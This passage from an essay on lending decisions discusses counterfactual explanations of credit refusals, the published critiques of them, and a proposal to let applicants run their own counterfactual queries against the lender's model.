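Until such results exist, a lender can limit the problem by recording the model version, the instructions and the measured rates with each explanation. It could also promise to approve anyone who makes the stated change within, say, six months, even if it has changed models by then. The lender would then bear the risk of an update instead of the applicant.

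### What a short explanation can hide

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticise both counterfactuals and the reasons that US lenders give. Both include only a few facts out of many, and the decision-maker chooses which ones. It can leave out a factor that would embarrass it, or steer people towards changes that suit its own business.

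Even an honest lender has to make assumptions about what is easy for an applicant. It might treat a £6,000 raise and two more years in a job as equally difficult, though a carer may find one impossible and the other routine. A change made to get a loan can also do harm elsewhere in the applicant's life, as when a longer working day leaves no time for a sick parent. To choose suitable advice, the lender would have to learn much more about the applicant than she may want it to know. Barocas and colleagues see a tension here, because an explanation meant to respect her autonomy would require the lender either to guess at her circumstances or to pry into them.

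A counterfactual also treats the lender's policy as fixed. "You needed £36,000" doesn't explain why the threshold is £36,000, or why the lender counts years in a job. The lender chose these rules, but the explanation presents them as facts about what the applicant lacks.

Wachter and colleagues argued that a person doesn't need to understand the whole system to contest a decision. If a lender tells an applicant that a default on an earlier loan made the difference, and she never had a loan, she has found the error. If the lender says that the year she spent caring for someone made the difference, she can argue that this doesn't indicate whether she will repay. The Court of Justice evidently thought that this kind of information could be enough in a case about a credit score.

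This reply works when the explanation includes the fact she would dispute, but it fails when several changes would each have led to approval and the lender mentions only the harmless one. It also does little to help her challenge the policy itself. To show that the lender penalises carers in general, someone has to vary only whether the applicant is a carer across many applications, which a single applicant usually can't do.

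She could do more if the lender let her choose some of the edits. She might ask what the model would have answered if her father had not been ill, or if she had been 35, and the lender would run those versions and report the rates. The lender would lose some of its control over which facts come to light, but would not have to reveal the model's internals. However, repeated questions could help people game the system, and none of the three laws expressly requires lenders to offer this. Unless a regulator or court could check, she would still have to trust the lender to run the same model, version and instructions that it had used to refuse her.
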